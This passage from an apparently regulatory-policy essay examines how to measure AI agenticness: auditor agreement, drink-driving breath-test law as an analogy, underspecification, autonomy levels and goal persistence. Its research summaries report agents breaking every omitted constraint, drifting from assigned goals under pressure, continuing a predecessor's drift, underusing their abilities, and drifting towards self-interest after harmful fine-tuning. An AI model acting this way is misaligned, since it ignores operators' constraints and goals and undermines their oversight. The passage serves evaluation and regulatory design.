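The same auditors are therefore almost always right about a system at 4, but right only slightly more than half the time about a system at 6. Their intraclass correlation could still be 0.80, as in the example above, if the systems in the sample varied enough. A reliability study needs to include many borderline systems, because a sample of obvious cases can produce a high coefficient without testing the difficult ones.

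Averaging the scores of four auditors lowers the standard deviation to 0.5 and cuts the chance of putting the refund agent above the line from 31% to 16%. But averaging only reduces independent errors, so if all four auditors misread the rubric in the same way, their average contains the same mistake.

### What the law adds

Researchers can publish a score with a margin of error without having to act on it, but a regulator has to decide whether the duty applies, and the company has to comply with the decision. This creates five further requirements for the measurement.

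Companies need to know their duties in advance. The shop must know whether it has to hire someone to supervise the refund agent before it switches the agent on. A score that assessors can only calculate after months of operation comes too late, even if it is accurate.

Similar companies should also get equal treatment. If two shops run identical refund agents with a true score of 5.5 but use different auditors, in 43% of cases only one shop would have to pay for supervision. Systematic differences between auditors are worse than random ones, because they would put the shop with the stricter auditor at a disadvantage every year.

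A company must be able to see the evidence behind its AI system's agenticness score and have a way to show that the score is wrong. A second assessor can check a setting in a configuration file, but if the evidence is only an expert's overall impression, a different impression from a second expert doesn't show which of them is right.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose an auditor gives the refund agent a 6.3 and nothing else is known about it. With a standard deviation of 1, the probability that its true score is above 6 is about 62%. That could be enough where a regulator must show that something is more likely than not, but it is far too low for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

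Finally, the two errors do unequal harm. A score that is too high makes the shop pay for needless supervision, and one that is too low leaves a risky agent unsupervised. If missing a risky agent is three times as harmful as needless supervision, the expected harm is lowest when the duty applies to every system with at least a one-in-four probability of being above the threshold. Where wrongly placing a system above the threshold could lead to a criminal penalty, legislators usually accept more missed cases to avoid that error.

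A safety margin can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Suppose lawmakers protect companies by capping at 5% the chance that a system with a true score of exactly 6 falls under the duty. The duty would then have to begin at a measured score of about 7.6, and a system with a true score of 7 would escape it 74% of the time.

### How drink-driving law handles error

The law already relies on measurements with known errors. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance for England and Wales gives the legal limit for drivers as 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. The driver gives two specimens, and only the lower reading counts. Prosecutors do not bring a charge for exceeding the limit if the result is below 40.

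These margins are partly political choices. Scottish prosecutors reduced their allowance for marginal cases when a lower drink-drive limit took effect in December 2014, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Crown cuts drink drive margin of error as new limits come in* (2014), although the instruments had not become more accurate.

The Home Office's *A Guide to Type Approval Procedures for Evidential Breath Alcohol Analysis Instruments* (2013) sets out what a new instrument must achieve before the police in Great Britain can use it. The models now in service passed an earlier guide from 1994, as Dstl's *Assessment of police electromagnetic compatibility and radio frequencies* (2023) notes. Under the 2013 guide, each test proceeds as follows:

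1. The instrument clears itself with clean air and confirms that it reads zero.
2. It checks its calibration at the legal limit. For a limit of 35, the reading must be between 32.0 and 37.9.
3. It analyses two breath specimens and confirms a zero reading after each. The results count only if they differ by no more than 15% of the lower one or 5 micrograms, whichever is greater.
4. It repeats the calibration check and prints the results, rounded down to whole micrograms.

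The calibration check uses a gas with a certified concentration of alcohol. Some instruments simulate it internally, but they stop working after 28 days without a check against a certified standard. The manufacturer must service every instrument every six months and may not change an approved model, including its software, without official consent.

A breath-alcohol instrument in service may read at most 2 micrograms too high near the legal limit of 35. A driver at the limit should therefore get a reading of no more than 37, below the 40 at which prosecution begins. New instruments may be off by at most 2 micrograms in either direction, and the standard deviation of their readings must be no more than a third of that. With a margin of three standard deviations on the agenticness scale, the duty would start at 9 out of 10, which would exempt nearly every system.

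The 2013 guide also requires the manufacturer to arrange a validity test at an accredited laboratory. The laboratory mixes 18 other substances with the alcohol, one at a time, and checks how far each one raises the reading. But an instrument may still read up to 10 micrograms too high in the presence of a set amount of acetone without displaying a warning. That error is larger than the gap between the limit and the level for prosecution.

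Drivers can challenge a reading. The courts presume that the device worked properly, but if there is evidence that it did not, the prosecution must satisfy the court that it did. If a driver gives a specimen hours after driving, an expert can estimate the earlier alcohol level from the rate at which the body eliminates alcohol, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Nobody can make a similar calculation for an AI agent that has since been updated, so an assessor who arrives after an incident needs a saved copy of the earlier version.

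### What agenticness lacks

The main difference is that agenticness has no reference standard. A laboratory can prepare a gas with a known concentration of alcohol and use it to correct any instrument that reads too high. An agenticness score of 6 has no meaning apart from the rubric and the people who apply it, so a laboratory cannot prepare an AI system with a known score for the same purpose.

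Regulators could create a partial substitute by having a panel score a fixed set of example systems. New auditors would rate the same systems, and those who differed too much from the panel would need more training. This could make auditors more consistent, but it would calibrate them to the panel's opinion, so they would learn to overlook any part of agenticness that the panel had overlooked.

Breath testing also has an international standard. The British guide is based on a recommendation by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, and Australia's National Measurement Institute (2025) has adopted a later edition with some changes. AI systems have no standardised measure even of autonomy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observed.

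Drink-driving law also avoids the harder measurement by making it an offence to drive with more than a certain amount of alcohol in the body, so the prosecution does not have to prove that the driver was impaired. A separate offence of driving while unfit does require evidence of impairment. Legislators could similarly base a duty on something easy to measure, such as the largest payment an agent can make without approval. They would then have to show that this feature is a good enough indicator of the risk they want to reduce.

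### A checklist for measures of agenticness

The following questions apply to any score, test or inventory that a legislator might use:

1. **Property.** Which property does it measure, and which parts of that property does it leave out?
2. **Validity.** Does the result change when the property changes, and stay the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of a brochure?
3. **Agreement.** Have assessors rated the same systems separately, and how far did they agree beyond chance, especially on borderline systems?
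4. **Stability.** Does an unchanged system get the same result again, and which changes to a system require a new measurement?
5. **Error at the threshold.** How large is the typical error, and how many systems are close enough to the threshold for it to matter?
6. **Reference.** Is there anything apart from the assessors' own opinions against which someone can check them?
7. **Notice.** Can a provider or deployer work out the result before it launches the system?
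8. **Challenge.** Can the company see the evidence and have someone else repeat the measurement?
9. **Doubt.** Who has to prove the result, and does the margin of error favour the party that a mistake would hurt most?

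## Underspecification: how much is left for the system to decide

Underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how, depends more on the wording of instructions than the other three characteristics that Chan and colleagues list. A shop can change how underspecified its system's task is by editing a text file, without changing the model, the tools or the refund limit.

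### The machine-learning sense of the word

Chan and colleagues cite *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) for the term "underspecification", but that paper uses it for a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline (the data, code and settings that produce a model) underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on data held out from training. Two models that differ only in the random number used to start their training can get the same test result and then behave differently in a hospital. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

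In both senses of underspecification, several solutions are acceptable and one must be chosen. In a training pipeline, the choice is made before anyone uses the model, and the remaining variety is a defect. An agent makes a new choice with every task, which is why companies buy agents. A program that sorts photos of kettles into "broken" and "intact" may come from a badly underspecified pipeline, yet it has almost nothing to decide in Chan and colleagues' sense. A statute that didn't define "underspecification" could lead auditors to examine the training records when they should be reading the shop's instructions.

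In recent work on agents, "underspecification" means missing information about a task. According to *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a request is underspecified when it and the available context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. That can include an unclear goal, whereas Chan and colleagues assume that someone has given the goal and left the method open. Real instructions often leave both the goal and the method unclear.

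### A property of the system and its instructions together

Suppose two shops run the same refund agent and differ only in the written instructions they give it. One gives it a single line, "Settle complaints fairly." The other gives it a forty-page manual that lists faults, the evidence required for each, and the amount to pay. A customer writes that her new kettle works but arrived scratched. In the first shop, the model has to decide whether a scratch deserves a full refund, a partial one or nothing, while in the second, the manual sets a 10% refund for cosmetic damage.

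Underspecification belongs to a system together with its instructions. Chan and colleagues explain it as specifying a task without specifying how to solve it, so it depends on what the instructions leave out. This counts against reading the word "can" in the definition to mean that underspecification belongs to the product alone. On that reading, both agents would have the same underspecification, because the second could also settle complaints without its manual. Ability matters too, because a spreadsheet given the one-line instruction would have everything left open but would settle no complaints.

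Underspecification also depends on context. "Refund my kettle" is clear if the customer has bought one kettle, but not if she has bought three. An auditor therefore can't score underspecification from the software alone, and needs at least the agent's current instructions and a sample of the cases it handles.

### Hard cases

A system that calls a model only once, within a fixed procedure, can still leave the deciding choice to the model. Suppose a program looks up an order, asks a model whether the customer's claim is justified, and then pays or refuses. Ordinary code fixes the sequence of steps, but if the prompt doesn't say what makes a claim justified, the model has to choose the standard, and that one choice determines whether the customer is paid.

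A long system prompt, the standing text that a scaffold passes to the model with every request, can also mislead an auditor. Thirty pages of a forty-page prompt might be about tone and product details. Even relevant rules leave the agent less to decide only if the model follows them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 requirements across three tasks and found that putting them all in one prompt hurt performance, because the models had limited ability to follow long, complex instructions. Newer models may cope better, but an auditor still has to choose whether to score the prompt or the agent's behaviour.

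A standing instruction can become less specific over time, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a shop tells its agent in January to refund anyone affected by a product recall. In June, a manufacturer recalls only the kettles from one factory, and the shop's order records don't show where a kettle was made. The instruction was clear in January, but now the agent has to decide which kettle buyers to refund, so an underspecification score from January would no longer apply.

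Finally, one agent may write instructions for others. For example, a planning agent might be told to "clear the backlog of complaints" and send ten worker agents a detailed list of steps. Each worker would score low on underspecification by itself, even though no person chose the steps. Chan and colleagues' definition refers to goals that operators or designers provide, so it makes sense to score the whole group of agents against the human's instruction.

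### Whether code or the model chooses the next step

Few existing metrics measure how much is left for the system to decide. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys evaluation methods under five dimensions of agenticness, none of which is underspecification. One metric it describes, the Tool Dexterity Index, adds a point when an agent uses a tool optimally, subtracts one for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. The index measures how good an agent's choices are, so an agent with three decisions to make would score the same as one with three hundred if both chose equally well.

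Anthropic's *Building effective agents* offers a simpler test, which is whether predefined code paths determine the sequence of steps (a "workflow") or the model directs its own process and use of tools (an "agent"). An auditor needs the scaffold's source code to apply this test. The refund agent is an agent in this sense because the model's output determines each next step.

Auditors examining the same code should agree on clear cases, but mixed designs are harder to classify. Anthropic lists "orchestrator-workers" as a workflow, even though its central model breaks the task into subtasks that nobody defined in advance. An auditor following Anthropic's list would call such a system a workflow, but one following its definition could call it an agent. The test also can't distinguish the shop with one line of instructions from the shop with forty pages, since both run the same loop.

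### Counting the choices left open

An auditor could instead count the options that remain at each step, using the instructions and a list of the tools with their permitted inputs. The refund agent has three tools, but its payment tool accepts any amount up to 200 euros, which makes 20,000 possible payments if the smallest unit is a cent. One auditor might count a payment as one option and another as 20,000, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either count. Counting also gives the choice of greeting in the apology as much weight as the decision to pay. An auditor could leave out trivial choices, but would then have to judge which ones are trivial.

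Auditors can instead use records of past work to rate how explicitly someone asked for each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how a model re-graded coding-agent sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. The model rated from 0 to 10 how explicitly the user had requested the action. This comes closer to measuring underspecification than counting tools does. Auditors would need the full conversation and the standing instructions, and they could still disagree about whether "settle this complaint" is an explicit request for a refund.

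Auditors can also use the records to see how an agent handles a gap in its instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries by whether the agent asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and proceeds, or doesn't acknowledge a gap. A stated assumption gives the auditor a written record of what the system decided. If the agent doesn't acknowledge a gap, the auditor has to find it unaided, and two auditors may find different gaps.

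### Variation over repeated runs

If instructions leave much open, an agent might handle the same task differently each time. An auditor can run it many times on one customer complaint and calculate the entropy of the results, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of runs with each result. If 90 of 100 runs end in a full refund and 10 in a partial one, the entropy is 0.47 bits. An even split between the two gives 1 bit, and identical results give 0.

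The auditor needs a working copy of the agent and a test environment where it can't pay anyone. A few runs are not enough. If the agent takes an unusual route 10% of the time, three runs will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³), and it takes 29 runs to get that below 5%. Auditors also have to agree on what makes two routes different, since one might count a change in the order of two database queries as a new route and another might not. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from instructions to see how agents respond, compares the states in which repeated runs end. That avoids disagreements about the order of steps, but it can miss something the agent did on the way, such as opening another customer's file.

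The measure has a deeper validity problem, because an agent can be consistent about something nobody specified. If the model always pays a full refund for scratches, the entropy is zero even though the shop never set that rule. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *AM-Bench*. They adapted 48 computer tasks, each with a complete set of instructions and six versions in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four scaffolds, for 20,160 runs in total. When the instructions omitted the constraints, agents completed 77.5% of the tasks, and every completed run broke the omitted constraints, so an auditor measuring variation among completed runs would have found none on this point.

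### The five levels of user involvement

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, Knight First Amendment Institute) classifies agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and decides, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences when the agent asks |
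| 4 | Approver | Supplies passwords, removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability. The certificate it proposes would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a change to any of these could invalidate the certificate.

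User involvement overlaps with underspecification but is a different property. An agent that follows a detailed manual with nobody watching could be at level 5 and still have little to decide. The refund agent is at level 4 for large refunds, which a clerk approves, and arguably at level 5 for small ones. Auditors might also disagree about who the user is. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as the person or AI system that makes the initial request. For the refund agent, that could be the customer, who approves nothing, or the shop. For the ten worker agents, it is the planning agent, so a worker could be at level 2 without any human collaborator.

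Reading the code is only a preliminary check in their view, because it does not capture how users and agents interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation":

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a threshold T, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, a person or another AI system helps as a level 4 user would, by approving or rejecting actions.
3. The helper does more in each further round until the agent reaches T, and the evaluator assigns the level from a record of the help given.

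The result depends on the success threshold T. If the refund agent handles 85% of complaints correctly by itself, it is at level 5 when T is 80% but no higher than level 4 when T is 90%. The procedure also gives weak agents lower levels, even though a shop might leave a poor refund agent unsupervised however much help it would need to reach T. The definition concerns how much involvement an agent's design provides for, but the evaluation measures how much the agent needs in order to succeed.

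Agents designed to consult users may also fail to do so. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that language models working on software tasks rarely interacted with the user unless encouraged, and even then had difficulty telling incomplete instructions from complete ones. In AM-Bench, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions under one scaffold and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three. An auditor needs usage records to know how much users are involved, and that involvement can change without a new model. Anthropic reported that the longest uninterrupted turns in its coding agent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between late September and early January, with no jumps when it released new models.

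### Goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many junctions. Their scale starts at 0, for a system without a goal, and continues as follows:

- **GC.1:** The agent can pursue a single goal fairly directly.
- **GC.2:** It can pursue a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions.
- **GC.3:** It can break a complex goal into subgoals and pursue them fairly directly.
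- **GC.4:** It can balance and sequence many subgoals, which may be difficult in themselves.
- **GC.5:** It can also generate goals of its own without limit and interpret underspecified objectives.

An auditor would need a description of the tasks and evidence of how the agent plans. Two auditors could easily disagree about the refund agent, because looking up an order, paying the refund and apologising could count as one sequence (GC.2) or three subgoals (GC.3). They could also consider the number of steps in the plan, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest as a rough indicator. For their index, Staufer and colleagues tested goal complexity in practice by requiring three unaided tool calls and the ability to work from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. Tool calls are easy to count, but three searches of a catalogue would meet that requirement.

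The scale has more serious faults as a measure of underspecification. Its levels describe what an agent can do, so the score stays the same whether the shop writes one line of instructions or forty pages. Only the top level includes interpreting underspecified objectives, although ordinary chatbots have to interpret vague requests all the time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also count constraints as a source of complexity. The forty-page manual is full of constraints, so it could make the agent's goal more complex while leaving the agent less to decide. A law that used goal complexity as a substitute for underspecification might penalise a shop for writing more careful instructions.

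### Whether the property is too relative for a legal score

This supports an objection to using underspecification in law at all. A provider that sells the same agent to a thousand shops could not know the agent's score in advance, because the score changes with the shop, the complaint and the month, and a deployer can rewrite the instructions in an afternoon.

Legislators could reply by fixing a reference task and reference instructions. Every refund agent would receive the same complaints and the same page of text, and auditors would score what it did. Both the provider and the auditor could then run the test before the product went on sale. AM-Bench shows that researchers can build such material, and also how much the results depend on the text. These are averages over all combinations of model and scaffold:

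| Instructions | Tasks completed | Runs that kept to the full set of constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% |

The rankings changed too. Two OpenAI models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth out of five, on average, with incomplete ones. A DeepSeek model was last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing. Some of this reflects the test's design. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask could leave its task unfinished. Still, whoever wrote the reference instructions for a law would partly determine which products scored highest.

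Fixed instructions also change what the score means. If every system gets the same text, the remaining differences come from the systems' abilities and built-in behavior, so the test would measure how well a product fills gaps rather than how many gaps a particular shop has left. That could support a duty on the provider, but a shop that writes one line of instructions would get the same score as one that writes forty pages. Complete reference instructions would also be unrealistic. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which people who had to pass on a full instruction through a chat interface conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

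A compromise would use the same complaints for every shop but each shop's own instructions. Two auditors would separately read a shop's manual and record, for each of perhaps fifty complaints, either the action the manual requires or that it leaves the matter open. The score would be the share left open. This method would distinguish the two shops, and comparing the auditors' answers would show how far they agreed. It would measure only how much the manual leaves open, so someone would still have to test whether the agent follows the manual. Regulators would also need a different set of complaints for each trade, and would have to replace them as products and customers' problems changed.

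## Goal persistence: what behavioural tests can show

A detailed manual leaves the refund agent less to decide, but it doesn't determine how persistently the agent pursues its goal. Suppose the shop's payment system rejects a refund because of a technical fault. One agent apologises to the customer and closes the complaint. Another tries again every hour until the payment goes through. A third asks the accounts department for a bank transfer instead. All three could have the same instructions and tools, but they differ in goal persistence, the part of goal-directedness that shows over time, through setbacks, distractions and long tasks.

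Chan and colleagues define goal-directedness as behaving as if designed or trained to achieve a quantifiable objective. Their definition doesn't include a formula that an assessor could use, but researchers have since proposed two. One measures how well an assumed goal predicts a system's behaviour, and the other measures how much of its ability a system uses to pursue a goal it has been given.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

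The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An assessor calculates its score as follows:

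1. Choose a decision (left or right) and a goal that might explain it. Here the goal is a utility function that gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing except the goal. In this case, that means going towards the cheese with some fixed probability.
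3. Pick the level that best predicts what the mouse did, which is 80%.
4. Measure the accuracy of that prediction as the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual choices: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
5. Subtract the accuracy of a coin toss, ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

With several decisions, the assessor adds up the differences:

MEG = maximum over the model behaviours of the expected value of Σ [ln p(decision) − ln(1 / number of options)]

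A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system whose decisions can't affect the outcome. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score.

Some features of the measure would be awkward in a law. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases. The score also grows with the number of decisions. A refund agent that correctly pays or refuses 90% of claims would score 0.37 for one claim and 3.7 for ten, so a legislator would have to fix the number of claims or divide the score by it.

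The assessor's choice of outcome matters even more. If nobody knows the system's goal, the assessor can try many utility functions and keep the highest score. But any system that follows a fixed rule perfectly "optimises" the goal of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in calculating a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. An assessor should use outcomes outside the system, such as the money that customers receive. If the assessor's list of outcomes omits the one that matters, the score will be misleadingly low.

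They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it towards a cliff. The agent's score fell when they made it act randomly more often, as it should. A perfect agent's score also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The calculation may take too much computing power for larger systems. It also requires the assessor to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, so logs from the shop wouldn't be enough.

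### How much of its ability a system uses

A low MEG score can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it is bad at achieving it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as:

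goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Two of the blocks are 8 cm high and two are 5 cm, but the model has to measure them to find out which are which. Choosing two blocks at random gives 13 cm on average. If the model can measure well enough to recognise the tall blocks, it could reach 16 cm every time. If its towers average 15 cm, it scores (15 − 13) / (16 − 13) = 0.67.

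A score of 1 means the model used its full ability, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 means the assessor underestimated the model's ability.

Finding the 16 is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks and test the model on each separately. For the tower, they ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the real heights, picks the two blocks that then appear tallest, and adds up their real heights. The average of 10,000 simulations is the result expected if the model uses its full ability.

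A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has, while its partly random choices would score low on MEG. A statute that required "a test of goal-directedness" without naming the formula could therefore produce opposite results for the same product.

### The block-stacking experiment

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times per setting, with three, four and five blocks, on four tasks:

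| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks, with a random error in each reading, and build the tallest tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, but also build the towers move by move |
| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build |

The building tasks also tested persistence. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each update from the environment had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

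Most models did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure several times, and then built a poor tower from the single readings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower.

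The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property. A separate test supported this. The models had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapsed at a certain height, and could then rebuild it or give up. Their willingness to rebuild matched their scores on the main tasks, except among the Gemini models.

Motivational prompts had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, mainly with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than its measuring ability allowed.

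The scores depend on several assumptions. A model has to be able to work out how the subtasks fit together, otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues found in the logs that the models nearly always had the right general approach, though all of them needed a hint that their first idea for two equal towers might not be the best. A model also has to use its full ability on the short subtasks, or the estimate of that ability will be too low. A low score can also reflect a competing goal, such as a trained tendency to keep answers short. The researchers left out runs in which a model failed to finish within about 100 steps. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but a test of persistence should arguably include them.

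They also left out reasoning models, which produce a long chain of intermediate text before acting, because these models kept inventing the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. This is a serious gap now that reasoning models are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) illustrates how much reasoning can change a behavioural measurement. In a small model fine-tuned on data that was 75% harmful, measured drift towards self-interest was 21 percentage points without reasoning but only 5 after 256 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). Self-interest is a different property from persistence, but the experiment is a reason not to generalise results between reasoning and non-reasoning models.

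The block-stacking results therefore cover only non-reasoning models available in early 2025. Later studies have used different tasks and scores, so they don't show whether newer models would also stop measuring too early.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to office work. The agents had to collect a set number of items from software repositories, and an external program checked that each item was valid and not a duplicate. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, completed many tasks that required 50 items. With 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine runs in each condition. Nine runs give a wide margin of error (a 95% interval from about 7% to 70%), but assessors are unlikely to disagree about the count itself. The test doesn't adjust for ability, so an agent that loses track of its list gets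 the same result as one that stops early.

### Goal drift in long tasks

Other researchers measure the opposite of persistence, goal drift, which is an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as maximising profit. The agents then received news articles and emails promoting a competing goal, such as cutting carbon emissions, but none of these ordered them to change course.

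The drift score compares two runs, one without pressure and one with it. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal in the first run and 60% in the second, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers averaged this over 20 pairs of runs. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Adding two sentences that told the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case, so an assessor would get very different scores for the same model depending on whether the prompt included them.

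In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then notice when to switch back to reducing emissions directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a misaligned investment decision in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Agents usually drifted more through inaction, because they stopped buying polluting stocks but failed to sell those they already held. An assessor who looked only at the agents' purchases would have missed this drift.

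Arike and colleagues also tried to find the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions did not explain it. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense, drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to repeat patterns from earlier in the conversation, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

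The trading test's developers advised against using it to compare future models, because the best model they tried already drifted so little. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inherited Goal Drift* that this advice was sound. They gave the trading task to newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with an even more explicit prompt. Apart from small fluctuations, none of these models drifted in 30 rounds of pressure.

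The result changed when Menon and colleagues had the newer models take over from a weaker one. They let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 rounds, then had each newer model continue from its record for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Across all the trading experiments, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift. Most models recovered easily from a bad start in a second simulation, in which agents had to put insured patients first in an emergency-room queue despite pressure to treat the sickest first. An assessor who ran only one of these tests would have got either a clean result or an alarming one, depending on the test.

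Another of their experiments shows that persistence can't be judged without specifying which goal is in force. The researchers told the agent to maximise profit for 15 rounds, then changed its instructions to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers counted this as a failure because the goal was out of date, though keeping to a goal despite a change in situation sounds like high persistence. The refund agent could raise the same problem if the shop changed its policy during a complaint.

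*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) also distinguishes two forms of drift: "commitment drift", where the intention is missing from the agent's later working text, and "binding drift", where the intention is still there but is no longer connected to the right object. A refund agent with commitment drift might start discussing kettles and never settle the complaint, while one with binding drift might refund the wrong order. An agent with binding drift is still pursuing a goal, so a low persistence score would be misleading.

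Persistence also depends on the goal. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) moved the test to realistic programming work and found that agents broke some kinds of constraint much more readily than others. It lists how well a constraint fits the model's trained values as one factor, along with pressure and accumulated context. Some research on "drift" doesn't concern goals. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions and found strong drift in Claude Opus 5 but almost none in GPT-6. A model can change its tone without changing its goals, so an assessor shouldn't use such a result as evidence about persistence.

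### Looking inside the model

When an agent takes a wrong turn, behavioural tests can't show whether it had stopped pursuing its goal or had misunderstood where it was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines behavioural tests with an examination of a model's internal states. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI has published, had to navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with varying numbers of walls, to reach a goal square.

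The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. But it was easily distracted. When the researchers placed a key that opened nothing in some grids, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys lead to progress. This kind of test is simple and useful for an assessor because any two people can count how often an agent picks up a useless key.

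The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activations. It was right about 70% of the time and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. The researchers then treated these predictions as the model's map of the grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on this map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an imprecise map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

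The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it first appears. Averaged over grid sizes, about 87% of the moves were optimal on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than its supposed map did. The probe's map explained more moves when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but a looser standard would tend to have that effect anyway. Changing the activations directly altered the model's moves only when the researchers intervened in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. The probe may therefore have found information that the model holds but does not use in the way the map suggests.

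*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence of a causal link. The researchers gave a programming model the beginning of a wrong line of code and checked whether the model could still return to its next subgoal. They could often detect the correct subgoal inside the model even when the code it wrote did not follow that subgoal. In some cases, doubling the contribution of the components that carried the subgoal brought the model back to it.

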